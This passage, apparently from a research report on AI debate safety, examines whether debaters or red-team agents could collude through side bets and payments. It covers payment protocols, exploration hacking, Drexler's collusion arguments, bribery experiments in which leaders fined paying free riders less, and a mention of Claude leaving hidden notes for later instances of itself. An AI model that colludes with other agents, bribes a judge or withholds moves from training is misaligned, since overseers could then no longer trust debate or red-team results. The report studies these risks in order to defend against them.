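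The SEC also says shareholders might want to allow some hedging. Executives often have much of their wealth in one company, so they may reject risky projects that would benefit shareholders who own shares in many companies. A hedge could make executives more willing to take on those projects. According to the SEC, the 2015 study found no significant change in companies' investment or risk when insiders hedged. There is clear evidence that hedges reduce what executives have at stake, but much weaker evidence that they make executives work less hard.

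Ordinary contract law makes these hedges enforceable, and a legal duty to report them makes them visible. Two AI debaters might have no enforceable contracts and no duty to report. The closest equivalent would be an agent that holds money and bets through a real market, since the principal could demand its trading records. If two debaters agreed to settle a bet by conceding later debates, there would be no trading records to inspect.

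### Contests that forbid bets and contests that allow them

Sports bodies often ban competitors from betting either for or against themselves. Major League Baseball's Rule 21 permanently excludes anyone who bets on a game in which they have a duty to perform, with no exception for bets on their own team. Pete Rose, the manager of the Cincinnati Reds, accepted a permanent ban in 1989 after an investigation that used betting records and the testimony of associates. In 2004 he admitted betting on the Reds, but said he had always bet on them to win.

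A bet on one's own team to win increases the incentive to win that game, but it can also affect how the team plays its other games. A manager who bets on only some of his team's games has a reason to save his best pitchers for those games. An AI debater with a limited computation budget might similarly save it for the debates it had bet on. A complete ban on betting avoids this problem and is also simpler to apply, since the league does not have to work out how each bet affected the bettor's incentives.

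Poker is more permissive. The last few players in a tournament often agree to divide the remaining prizes, and many organisers allow this and pay the agreed shares themselves. Friends also agree before a tournament to swap shares of their winnings, and they rely mainly on trust and reputation to collect.

A swap has the same form as the side bet between Alice and Bob. If the two exchange 10% of their winnings and the prize is 10 points, the winner keeps 9 and the loser gets 1. In the earlier model, where effort reduces a debater's payoff, this lowers each debater's effort from 0.5 to 0.4. In a poker tournament with hundreds of entrants, two friends who swap 10% may never sit at the same table, so the effect on effort is usually much smaller.

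Some poker organisers require players who make a deal to leave part of the money for the winner. This gives the players a reason to keep competing, but it may be a weak one. If Alice and Bob split 8 of their 10 points equally and played for the remaining 2, the spread would be 2 and each would make an effort of only 0.1.

Poker organisers can tolerate deals over prizes because the players mostly supply the prize money themselves, and nobody relies on the result to learn whether something is true. The organisers are stricter about conduct that hurts other players. The rules of the Poker Tournament Directors Association, which many card rooms follow, penalise players who go easy on an opponent and disqualify those who deliberately lose chips to another player. A principal who runs a debate needs the contestants' effort, so these reasons for tolerating prize-splitting do not apply.

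### The deals nobody found

All these cases involve deals that left traces. Duggan and Levitt observe that people who engage in corruption try not to leave a trail. Asker could study the stamp ring because an outsider reported it and an anxious member had kept his faxes. The hedging studies rely on insiders' own reports. The SEC points out that a company's insiders may report no hedges because the company bans hedging, because they didn't want to hedge, or because they hedged and broke the law by not reporting it.

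The known cases therefore can't show how common side deals are, and they may not be typical. A ring that lasts 15 years and settles its accounts every quarter leaves far more evidence than two bidders who cooperate once. Rings that fell apart after a week are probably missing from the record too, which would make collusion look more stable than it is.

This problem affects the sumo study less because it covers nearly every top-rank bout, whether or not anyone suspected a fix. But its method finds only deals that cluster around the eighth win. If a wrestler took a gambler's money to lose in the first week of a tournament, his bout would look like any other defeat.

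## What would make a side deal hold between AI agents?

A side bet only works if the winner honors it. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the winner of their debate will give the loser 5 of the 10 points. Once the judge has ruled, the winner has all 10 points and gains nothing by giving any away. If both debaters foresee this, they argue as hard as they would without the bet. The sumo wrestlers got around this problem by meeting again, and the stamp dealers got around it by letting a driver do most of their bidding.

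No known experiment has tested whether AI debaters would honour a bet. The available evidence concerns payment systems for ordinary purchases and collusion between simple trading and pricing programs. Claims about how advanced systems would behave are based on argument.

### Why a winner might pay

Alice has a reason to pay Bob if they will debate each other again. In the earlier model, splitting the prize equally saves each debater 1.25 points of effort per debate. If Alice keeps the 5 points she owes and Bob never bets with her again, she loses that saving in every later debate, so paying is worthwhile only if she expects at least four more debates with him. For a 2-point bet, which saves 0.80 points per debate, she needs to expect an average of at least 2.5 more. Smaller bets are easier to sustain, but even a tiny one requires her to expect more than two further debates.

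A known end date can undo the arrangement. If the debaters know they will meet exactly ten times, the winner of the tenth debate has no reason to pay, so neither can rely on a bet in that debate. The winner of the ninth then has nothing to lose by keeping the money, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

The agents also have to remember who paid, and some may try to preserve memories they expect to lose. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a safety test in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

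If a third party holds the stakes, the debaters don't have to trust each other. Each deposits 5 points before the debate, and afterwards the holder gives both deposits to the loser. The winner can't refuse to hand over its points, but both debaters need 5 points before either has won anything, and somebody has to tell the holder who won. The holder can be a program. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, the game similarly forced agents to keep the promises they had signed.

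Reputation can help when two agents are unlikely to meet again. If Alice cheats Bob, Carol may refuse to bet with her. This works only if Carol hears about it and Alice can't return under a new name. Bob also can't complain publicly without revealing the bet to the principal.

Agents that can predict each other might need none of these supports. Hadfield and Koh describe program equilibrium, in which each player chooses a program that can read the other player's program. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both players could choose a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Both would then cooperate, and a player who switched to a different program would face defection.

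Two copies of a language model are in a similar position because they share the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour. But nobody can tell from those numbers whether the model will pay a debt. A copy could instead try to predict the other by asking what it would do in the other's place.

Even accurate prediction may not be enough to make a side bet hold, because the winner decides whether to hand over the agreed points after the loser has already held back. An agent that considers only what it can still gain will keep the points. An agent will hand them over only if it follows the policy that, before the debate, it would have wanted both copies to follow. Researchers could test this by letting pairs of models make a single bet with no memory of earlier games. If copies handed over the points more often than models from different developers, that would suggest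 similarity can help a deal hold.

### What agents can pay with in 2026

Many AI agents can now spend money, with varying degrees of human control. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents buy things for US ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Users must authorise each purchase, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Visa released a new version of its own wallet for AI agents that month, as PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports.

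Other systems don't require a person to approve each payment. In one of them, x402, an agent asks a server for data, and the server replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server checks the payment before delivering the data. *x402 payments*, a developer guide from the Base blockchain network, states that this needs no human approval and that agents can also pay each other.

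*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported total of more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period. That figure shows how widely people use the system, but not how often agents pay each other. The paper also compares x402 with three other systems, which differ in how they limit and record payments.

| System | How an agent pays | Limits and records |
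|---|---|---|
| x402 | Signs a payment when a server asks for one | The server or a payment service verifies and settles the signed payment |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Answers a request for payment with a credential | Requests can expire, and the service can issue receipts |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Pays a merchant with a restricted token | The token limits the amount, currency, merchant, session and time; the merchant keeps the checkout record |
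| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Pays under a signed authorisation called a mandate | Signed mandates and receipts cover both the purchase and the payment |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how an agent can buy something while its user is away. The user signs a mandate that limits what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The agent then signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment processor check it against those limits or have another party do so. Both return receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the user authorised and what each party saw.

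AP2's website calls this a complete audit trail, but the specification leaves open how long companies must keep the records and how anyone retrieves them. It also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. An investigator might be able to reconstruct a payment in detail, but only if the companies involved had kept the records.

These four systems move money, but they don't enforce promises that depend on a later verdict. *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. A client deposits a payment with a program, and a provider then submits work. An evaluator named at the start decides whether the program pays the provider or refunds the client. If the evaluator hasn't ruled by the deadline, the client can get the money back.

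Crapis and colleagues designed the scheme for paid jobs, not bets, and only the client puts up money. But a side bet that relied on a third party would also need a program or person to hold money until someone reported a result. The draft recommends that the program log each stage, including the deposit, the ruling and the payment. A principal that controls its agents' accounts could inspect that log.

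*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a companion system for reputation. Each agent gets an identity number, and an agent that accepts a task authorises its client to leave feedback, which can include proof of payment. Nobody can delete the blockchain entries that point to the feedback, but the feedback itself is stored elsewhere, and the draft does not guarantee that it will remain available.

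These systems don't automatically give a debater money. The principal decides whether an agent has a wallet or access to the internet. Debaters in a sealed training environment would have to trade something available inside it, such as a concession in a later debate.

### Would training produce side deals?

Ordinary debate training should discourage side deals whose payments don't count toward the reward. This is an inference from how reinforcement learning works, not an experimental result.

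Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher reward than usual. Suppose that raising the passport problem increases Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. With 10 points at stake, she earns an average of 1 point more when she raises it, so training makes her more likely to do so. If Bob privately gives her 3 points to stay silent but the training program counts only the judge's award, those 3 points have no effect on training, and Alice gradually becomes less likely to stay silent.

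The result changes if side payments count in the training score, as they might if a developer rewarded agents for their account balances. Alice would then score 2 points more by taking Bob's money and staying silent, and training would reinforce her silence. But Bob would give up 3 points to gain 1, so training would teach him to stop paying. As before, both could gain only if the deal saved something else the score counted, such as effort. Kolumbus and colleagues studied learning agents whose rewards included their payments, so their results don't show what happens when training ignores payments.

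Rewards that link several debates could also sustain a deal. If a developer scored each agent on a whole series, the debaters could trade wins as the sumo wrestlers did, provided that some wins counted for more than others. If training scores each debate separately, it penalises Alice for conceding one to Bob, and when Bob later concedes to her, it rewards what she said in that debate rather than her earlier concession.

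An agent might also start debate training with goals of its own. For example, it might try to get the judge to accept a particular answer, even when this lowers its reward. Ordinary training would discourage this behaviour as long as the agent sometimes tried something else.

Researchers could test this reasoning by training two groups of debaters that can pay each other. They would penalise effort in both groups but count the payments only in the first group's score. If the reasoning is right, only the first group will learn to hedge. If the second group also learned to hedge, its agents would probably be acting on goals from outside the debate, or training would be failing to explore the alternatives.

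### Moves that training never tries

Training can only break up a collusive pattern if the agents sometimes depart from it. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate depends on such departures. In a 2025 online discussion of the case, one reader suggested that the debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge and escape human control. The reply was that a debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could get more reward by pointing it out. If researchers could verify that further exploration would not bring significantly more reward, they would have some evidence against collusion.

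Training is more likely to find the better move if the agent tries it often. If Alice raises the passport problem in 1% of debates, 10,000 debates give her about 100 chances to learn that it works. If she raises it once in a million debates, she has a 99% chance of never raising it in those 10,000. She then stays silent, even though speaking would earn her more reward.

An agent might deliberately avoid a move so that training doesn't reinforce it. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

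Agents can also unintentionally get stuck avoiding an effective strategy. Hadfield and Koh cite a study of trading programs by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which random market movements made aggressive trading look unprofitable. The programs all stopped trying it and traded cautiously, so they never learned that it could work. Similarly, a debater might abandon a useful kind of argument because the judge misunderstood it early in training.

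Hadfield and Koh also cite work on pricing algorithms by Abada and Lambin, who suggest that too little exploration can cause collusion and that forcing more exploration pushes prices towards the competitive level. Both studies support the view that exploration matters, though neither concerns debaters or bets.

UK AISI therefore calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model couldn't earn much higher rewards with strategies it hasn't tried. One proposed test would keep Alice unchanged and train Bob further against her. If her reward fell substantially, Bob had probably left some of her weaknesses unexploited. But the test could be falsely reassuring if Bob kept avoiding those weaknesses during the extra training.

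Other proposals rely less on the debater's cooperation. Researchers could ask a trusted model for many arguments, pick the best, and estimate how much reward better exploration would bring. They could examine the debater's internal workings for signs of missed opportunities. They could also build models that avoid certain moves and check whether any training method makes those models explore.

UK AISI says it does not yet know how to obtain robust guarantees. It also says it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the desired equilibrium. Still, researchers would only have to measure missed reward, which may be easier than defining and detecting a secret plan.

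This approach suits private side bets, because a debater that honours one may give up official reward. It would be less useful if the side payments counted in the training score, since the debaters might then give up nothing. It also stops helping once training ends. UK AISI plans to continue training during deployment, because a debater that played well in training might not keep doing so.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

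Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish, highly capable AI systems that answer questions. He made this case in a 2022 essay and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, challenging some researchers' claim that sufficiently capable AI systems will always collude, whatever their designers do. The table below summarises the conditions he considers important.

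| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin the plan |
| Similarity | They share histories and objectives | Their histories and objectives differ |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through limited channels |
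| Interaction | They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes one decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | All know the circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of them |

Drexler points out that developers often have practical reasons to create the conditions in the right-hand column. They might use several different models to propose answers and others to criticise those answers. They might also prevent each model from learning between questions, so it can't build up a history of returned favours. If the models tried to deceive people together, any one critic might expose them.

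In an online discussion of the 2022 essay, a critic replied that very intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if they could all benefit. Each could imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough of the others to do the same. They wouldn't need to share goals or plan a response to every safeguard. People would be left out because they couldn't predict the systems well enough to join.

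Whether a side deal holds depends heavily on whether the systems choose independently. Suppose each system has a 90% chance of joining a deception. If they choose independently, two systems will both join 81% of the time, but 20 will all join only 12% of the time. If all 20 are copies that make the same choice, the chance that they all join is still 90%. Adding more systems therefore does much less to prevent a joint deception if they can predict and match each other's decisions.

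The participants also disagreed about whether opposed goals would prevent cooperation. Suppose two systems can either expose each other or stay silent. If they expose each other, people will switch both off. If they stay silent, each has an even chance of taking control. If each system values its own control at 1 and every other outcome at 0, silence is worth 0.5 to each and exposure is worth 0, so both gain by staying silent even though they are competing for control.

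If two agents' goals are exactly opposed, each values the other's control at −1. Silence is then worth 0 on average, the same as exposure, so they have no reason to cooperate. The critic accepted that one of two such systems might betray the other, but doubted that current training methods could produce exactly opposed goals. Another participant thought reversing a system's goal would be fairly easy. Rewarding debaters for beating each other may not give them opposed goals, because the goals they learn may not match their rewards.

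Drexler claimed that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent collusion, not that every group would be safe, so finding an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. The critic didn't offer a proof that collusion is inevitable, and accepted that developers might be able to stop weaker systems from cooperating, but doubted that those systems would be powerful enough to prevent others from building dangerous ones. Drexler replied that weaker systems could help people design and test defences before stronger ones arrived.

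One participant thought copies of the same AI were reasonably likely to collude and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that developers should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, but he argued that limiting communication could stop copies from coordinating when doing so required sharing new information. To catch deception, researchers could rerun a copy from a saved state and test how it responds to different situations.

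A debate between two copies of one model meets several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, because there are only two systems, they are alike, and they can read each other's statements. The main protection is that either debater can ruin a deal by exposing the other. One commentator agreed with Drexler that collusion can be avoided in large, carefully designed groups, but expected that in an unrestricted two-player game such as debate, it would become almost certain as the systems became far more capable than people.

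Experiments could help settle the dispute. They would support Drexler's position if collusion fell when researchers added different models or restricted memory and communication, and stayed low as the models became more capable. They would support the critic's position if more capable models from different developers increasingly found ways to cooperate under the same restrictions, especially ways the researchers had not anticipated.

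## Do AI agents pay each other to change behaviour?

Some AI agents do pay each other to change behaviour. In experiments from 2026, one language model often offered payments to the agent that could punish it, and that agent tended to punish payers less. Another model rarely offered payments. Language models also paid each other to cooperate when a program enforced their contracts, but they often broke their promises without enforcement.

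This evidence is about payments and contracts. In the experiments closest to side bets, models stake points on their own answers or rate their own chances of winning a debate. No known experiment lets debaters or red-team agents bet on each other's success.

### Paying the leader

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports 4,320 games that test whether private payments weaken an AI agent whose job is to keep others cooperating. In each game, five agents play 15 rounds, and one of them leads throughout. Each round, every agent receives 10 points and chooses how many to put into a public pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the setting, and divides it equally. Each point an agent contributes therefore returns only 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to that agent but raises the group's total. A free rider contributes nothing and still takes its share.

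The leader sees what everyone contributed and can fine the other members up to a limit each round. Fined points leave the game, so fines reduce the group's total unless they raise contributions.

In some of the games, members can also offer points to the leader or to each other, with a short private note. The leader accepts or rejects each offer and then sets the fines. Baltaji and Varshney adapted this from a game for human players, in which a leader who accepted a payment could not fine the payer. In their version, the leader can accept the points and still fine the payer, so any leniency is the leader's own choice.

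Every agent had instructions to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal ("own earnings" below). Others were also responsible for maximising the group's combined earnings ("group earnings"). A third set had both goals and had to put the group first whenever they conflicted ("group first"). All the agents in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

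With GPT-5.6 Luna, leaders were much gentler with free riders who offered them points. These are the average fines when nobody else could see the offers:

| Leader's instruction | Free rider offered nothing | Free rider offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The difference is large enough to determine whether an agent gains by free riding. A free rider keeps 10 points but gives up the 3 to 7 points its own contribution would have returned to it, so it gains 3 to 7 points before any fine. A fine of 7.7 points wipes out that gain in every setting, while a fine of 1.8 points never does. This calculation is rough because the fines are averages across games with different settings.

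Members appeared to adjust to how the leader responded to their offers. When a GPT-5.6 Luna member offered a payment and escaped a fine, it offered again and contributed nothing in the next round at least three-quarters of the time. When the leader turned an offer down, the member's next contribution rose by an average of 1.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the leader's instruction.

Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered the leader anything. When they did, leaders responsible for the group's earnings tended to fine them more. Haiku leaders often fined so heavily that the fines used up much of the group's gains from cooperation.

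### What happened to the group's earnings

A payment moves points from one agent to another, so it can't change the group's total directly. The total falls only if members contribute less or leaders impose more in fines. If nobody contributed and nobody paid a fine, the five agents would earn 50 points a round in total.

Baltaji and Varshney compared games without payments, games with payments, and games with payments in which a script controlled one member. The scripted member contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. They ran each kind with and without disclosure, which let everyone see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's replies and the fines, but not the private notes. The table gives the group's average earnings per round.

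| Model and leader's instruction | Disclosure | No payments | Payments | Payments and scripted free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | No | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 |
| | Yes | 98.4 | 78.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group earnings | No | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| | Yes | 88.6 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | No | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 |
| | Yes | 98.3 | 90.0 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | No | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 |
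| | Yes | 81.8 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group earnings | No | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| | Yes | 74.1 | 73.0 | 56.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | No | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| | Yes | 70.0 | 69.0 | 56.2 |

Allowing payments lowered the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 5.5% to 8.4% without disclosure and by 8.4% to 20.2% with disclosure. These drops were all statistically significant. In Haiku groups, the drop was significant only when the leader had no responsibility for the group.

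The scripted free rider did more damage, cutting earnings by 15% to 25% in most conditions. The drop was significant in every condition except Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first, without disclosure. When a member stops contributing, average earnings fall even if nobody else reacts. If that member would have put in *c* points, and each point returns ρ to every player, the fall is (ρ − 1/5)*c* per player. After Baltaji and Varshney subtracted this amount, the remaining loss in GPT-5.6 Luna groups was 2 to 9% of earnings without disclosure and 11 to 17% with it, so the other agents' reactions had reduced earnings further.

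In GPT-5.6 Luna groups, making payments to the leader visible seems to have encouraged them. Once members could see others paying and escaping fines, offers to the leader at least tripled. With the scripted free rider present, offers rose at least ninefold, though from a base of no more than 0.05 points per member per round. Contributions under leaders told only to maximise their own earnings fell by half, from 6.3 to 3.2 points.

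Disclosure also hurt Haiku groups that contained the scripted free rider, although their members seldom paid anyone. Under two of the three leader instructions, members contributed less when they could see that someone was contributing nothing, even though leaders generally fined the free rider. In games without the scripted free rider, disclosure raised earnings by 9.1% in Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first, but lowered them by 7.3% in GPT-5.6 Luna groups whose leaders looked after themselves.

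Members saw everything at once, so it is unclear whether their peers' behaviour or the leader's decisions discouraged them. A principal might get better results by disclosing only some of this information, or by disclosing it to someone who can replace the leader. Members in these games could see that the leader was lenient but couldn't do anything about it.

### What the link between offers and leniency can show

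Free riders who paid the leader received lower fines, which looks like bribery but doesn't prove that the payments caused the leniency. Members chose when to offer, so they may have learned to pay leaders who were already lenient, or may have paid more often in games where the leader had a smaller budget for fines. They may also have made more offers in rounds with several free riders, when the leader had to spread a limited budget among them. The note attached to an offer might have persuaded some leaders even without the points.

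Still, influence is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Without disclosure, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined paying members less at every level of contribution and under every instruction. They also set the fines just after deciding whether to take the payment.

The comparison between games with and without payments is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which games allowed them. Opening the payment channel lowered earnings. However, the channel also let members send notes and pay each other, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of paying the leader. In the Haiku groups with self-interested leaders, for example, earnings fell by 11.5% without disclosure even though members offered almost nothing, and fines rose by about a quarter.

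The researchers came closest to controlling payment with the scripted free rider, but it always paid and never contributed. A second version that neither contributed nor offered payment would have separated the effect of paying from the effect of free riding. Each game also used a single model and a fixed leader, so mixed groups might behave differently.

In a debate, the judge, not the opponent, is in the leader's position. Kovařík and Carey worried in 2019 that debaters might bribe or threaten the judge, and pointed out that the judge would only have to believe a debater's promise, even if the debater couldn't keep it. The GPT-5.6 Luna results give that worry some support when an AI judge has something to gain from the debaters. They are weaker evidence about Alice paying Bob, because Bob would be giving up his own chance of winning, while the leader gave up nothing by fining less.

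### Votes for rewards

A second study, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), examines private deals between agents that want the same job. It uses a similar pool with 20 tokens per agent per round, and adds a manager who can punish or reward the others. The agents elect a manager every five rounds. Before each vote, candidates can offer deals in private messages, most of which promise a reward in exchange for a vote.

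The researchers compared games where the manager received no salary with games where the manager received 5 extra tokens a round. They counted deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, which equals offers per game because each game has five agents and 20 rounds.

| Model | Offers without a salary | Offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
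| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

A manager earns a salary of 25 extra tokens between elections, and each token it spends on rewarding a voter gives that voter 3. The principal presumably wants the rewards to encourage contributions, but candidates can use them to buy votes. Both sides can gain from such a deal because the rules triple the payment.

Nothing in the game enforced these deals, and the agents fulfilled only 18% of those where Seyedin and colleagues could follow both the vote and the reward. The voter broke 39% and the manager 33%.

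It is also unclear how much the offers mattered. In groups where all agents used the same model, including all the salary games, the first elected manager won every later election. The deals may have helped some managers stay in office, but they never led to a manager being voted out.

The figures are rough because each condition had only five trials, Seyedin and colleagues give no estimates of variation, and nobody has checked their automatic sorting of messages against human judgement. Grok's rise from 0 to 1.4 could easily be noise. Qwen's jump is harder to dismiss, and so is the general pattern of three models making offers only once the job paid.

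### Contracts that help agents cooperate

Side payments can be useful when the principal wants cooperation. In Hughes and colleagues' games, they produced a great deal of cooperation among the simpler learning agents.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly, although all would do better by cooperating. In the contract version, every agent proposes a set of payments that depend on what the players do. The agents vote on the proposals, and if they accept the winning one, the game enforces it. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agents might agree that a player who defects alone compensates the other.

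Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 without any help and 0.80 with contracts, the highest of any arrangement tested. They scored 0.70 with a mediator that could play on their behalf and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When they could see a new partner's record, they scored only 0.23 to 0.32.

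The models had instructions to maximise their own points, and most of their written reasoning about whether to cooperate appealed to self-interest. A model can work out that a binding contract is worthwhile without any fondness for its opponent. If two debaters would both gain by making less effort, the skill they use to solve a prisoner's dilemma could also help them find a side deal.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of identical models cross a small board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square costs a chip of its colour, and each player starts with plenty of one colour and none of the other. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. Players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises, and on average the models failed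 to keep them 32% of the time. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

Contracts enforced by a program raised the pairs' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68% and the stronger player's didn't change significantly. When both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with contracts in code, compared with 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. Players with ordinary-language contracts often refused further trades because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed.

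One of the contract types in this study resembles a side bet, because the payment depends on an outcome. Each player could promise to pay the other up to 20 points if the player making the promise reached the goal. This gives the other player a reason to help, which is welcome on a board that both players can finish. Only one side can win a debate, so the same promise from Bob would give Alice a reason to help him beat her.

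These outcome contracts were often lopsided. On boards where only one player needed help, just one of the two stood to receive anything in 39% of cases. Language models can evidently agree on payments that depend on results, but some bargain badly. Wyse and colleagues tested mostly older models and usually played each board once per model and contract type. Small differences between contract types may therefore not replicate.

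Much of the effect in both studies depends on enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without it. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several weeks, while prices change and some deliveries go missing. Language-model agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and setting, and did so just as consistently when the contracts became easier to keep. Telling the agents not to break contracts, or giving them incentives not to, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned significantly less.

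This unreliability could reassure a principal, since no court will usually enforce a secret side bet. But the low rates show that it can change. If a one-sentence instruction can make agents keep their contracts with a customer, that habit might carry over to contracts with an opponent.

### Models that bet on their own answers

Bets between AI systems can also serve the principal. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) uses them to combine several models' predictions. Each model reports a probability and stakes an amount on it, and the principal averages the predictions, giving more weight to larger stakes.

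If model *i* stakes *w*, it receives

*w* × (its own score − the others' score − *k*·*w*),

where the scores measure accuracy and *k* is a constant that the principal chooses. The others' score doesn't depend on anything model *i* reports, so the model does best by reporting what it really believes. The last term makes large stakes increasingly expensive. If the model expects to beat the others by *A*, its best stake is *A*/(2*k*), and if it expects to do worse, it should stake nothing.

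For example, suppose *k* is 0.5 and three models predict 90%, 50% and 20%. Their expected margins over the others are 0.3, 0.1 and less than zero, so their stakes are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The average weighted by stake is 80%, compared with a simple average of 53%.

Luo and colleagues had small open models bet on their answers. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered research questions, and one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. A simple average of the eight answers was right 67.2% of the time. Weighting the answers by stake raised this to 87.1%, almost the 87.6% the model achieves with the abstract. Each copy set its stake using a small added network that learned from past payouts, rather than by reasoning in words.

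These bets are the opposite of a hedge, because a model earns more by being right. They also follow the principal's rules, so they are not side bets. But models still have an incentive to collude. In one of the two versions that Luo and colleagues propose, each model competes against the average of the others' scores. If three models stake equal amounts and two disagree, those two can gain at the third's expense by submitting the same report, for the same reason Carol and Dan could.

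### Debaters who rate their own chances

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) comes closest to a test of betting debaters. Ten language models debated policy questions in pairs, and after every speech each model placed a private "bet" from 0 to 100 on its own victory. The debaters exchanged no money or points, so the bets were confidence ratings.

The models were overconfident about winning, and arguing made them more so. In 60 debates between different models, average confidence rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end. In 62% of these debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. When models debated copies of themselves, average confidence rose from 64% to 75%. Even when they were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average confidence at the end was 57%.

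If these debaters placed real bets based on such ratings, most would bet on themselves and turn down a hedge. Suppose the winner must pay the loser 2 points. A debater that gives itself a 75% chance of winning expects to pay 1.5 points and receive 0.5, a net loss of 1 point. In the earlier model of Alice and Bob, the effort saved by this bet was worth only 0.80 points, so two debaters this confident would both refuse it.

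Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, began debates against a copy of itself with an average confidence of 43% that it would win, which fell to 36% when it was told the odds were even. Two debaters who both expect to lose have the strongest reason to hedge. All ten models are now old, and better-calibrated successors would lose some of the protection against hedging that overconfidence gives.

### The missing experiment

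To learn whether side bets damage debate, researchers would have to include them in the experiment. Mathematics would be a good subject, because the researchers could check the answers while a weaker judge could not. They could also plant an error in one debater's solution, after confirming that the other debater finds it when working alone. If that second debater then didn't point out the error in the debate, the researchers would know that it wasn't for lack of ability.

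The researchers should assign the bets at random at first. In some debates the winner would keep all 10 points. In others the winner would give the loser 2 or 5 of them, and in a last group the loser would pay the winner 2. If debaters respond to the gap between winning and losing as theory predicts, they should expose the fewest errors when the points are split equally and the most when the loser pays. Random assignment would avoid the problem in the bribery games, where the members who paid had chosen to.

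In a separate set of debates, the agents could propose and accept bets themselves, and a program would hold the stakes in half of these debates. Comparing this set with debates where the agents could talk privately but not transfer points would separate the effect of the bet from the effect of the conversation. The pairs should include both copies of the same model and models from different developers.

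Researchers would need to run these tests both on models that only read about the bet and on models trained on the points they end up with. Belotti and colleagues' results suggest that models that only read about the bet might ignore it altogether, so a null result from prompting alone would be weak evidence about trained debaters.

The judge's accuracy is the most important result, but small changes in it are hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 85% to 80% would take about 900 debates in each condition. The share of planted errors that debaters point out should change more, and would show whether they had stopped trying even when the judge happened to reach the right answer.

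A red-team version could be simpler. The attacker would first search for harmful prompts alone, so that researchers had a record of its most effective ones. It would then face the defender, and in some games it would be paid if the defender passed. If the attacker withheld its most effective prompts only in those games, that would be direct evidence of the problem.

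## How readily do language-model agents collude without payments?

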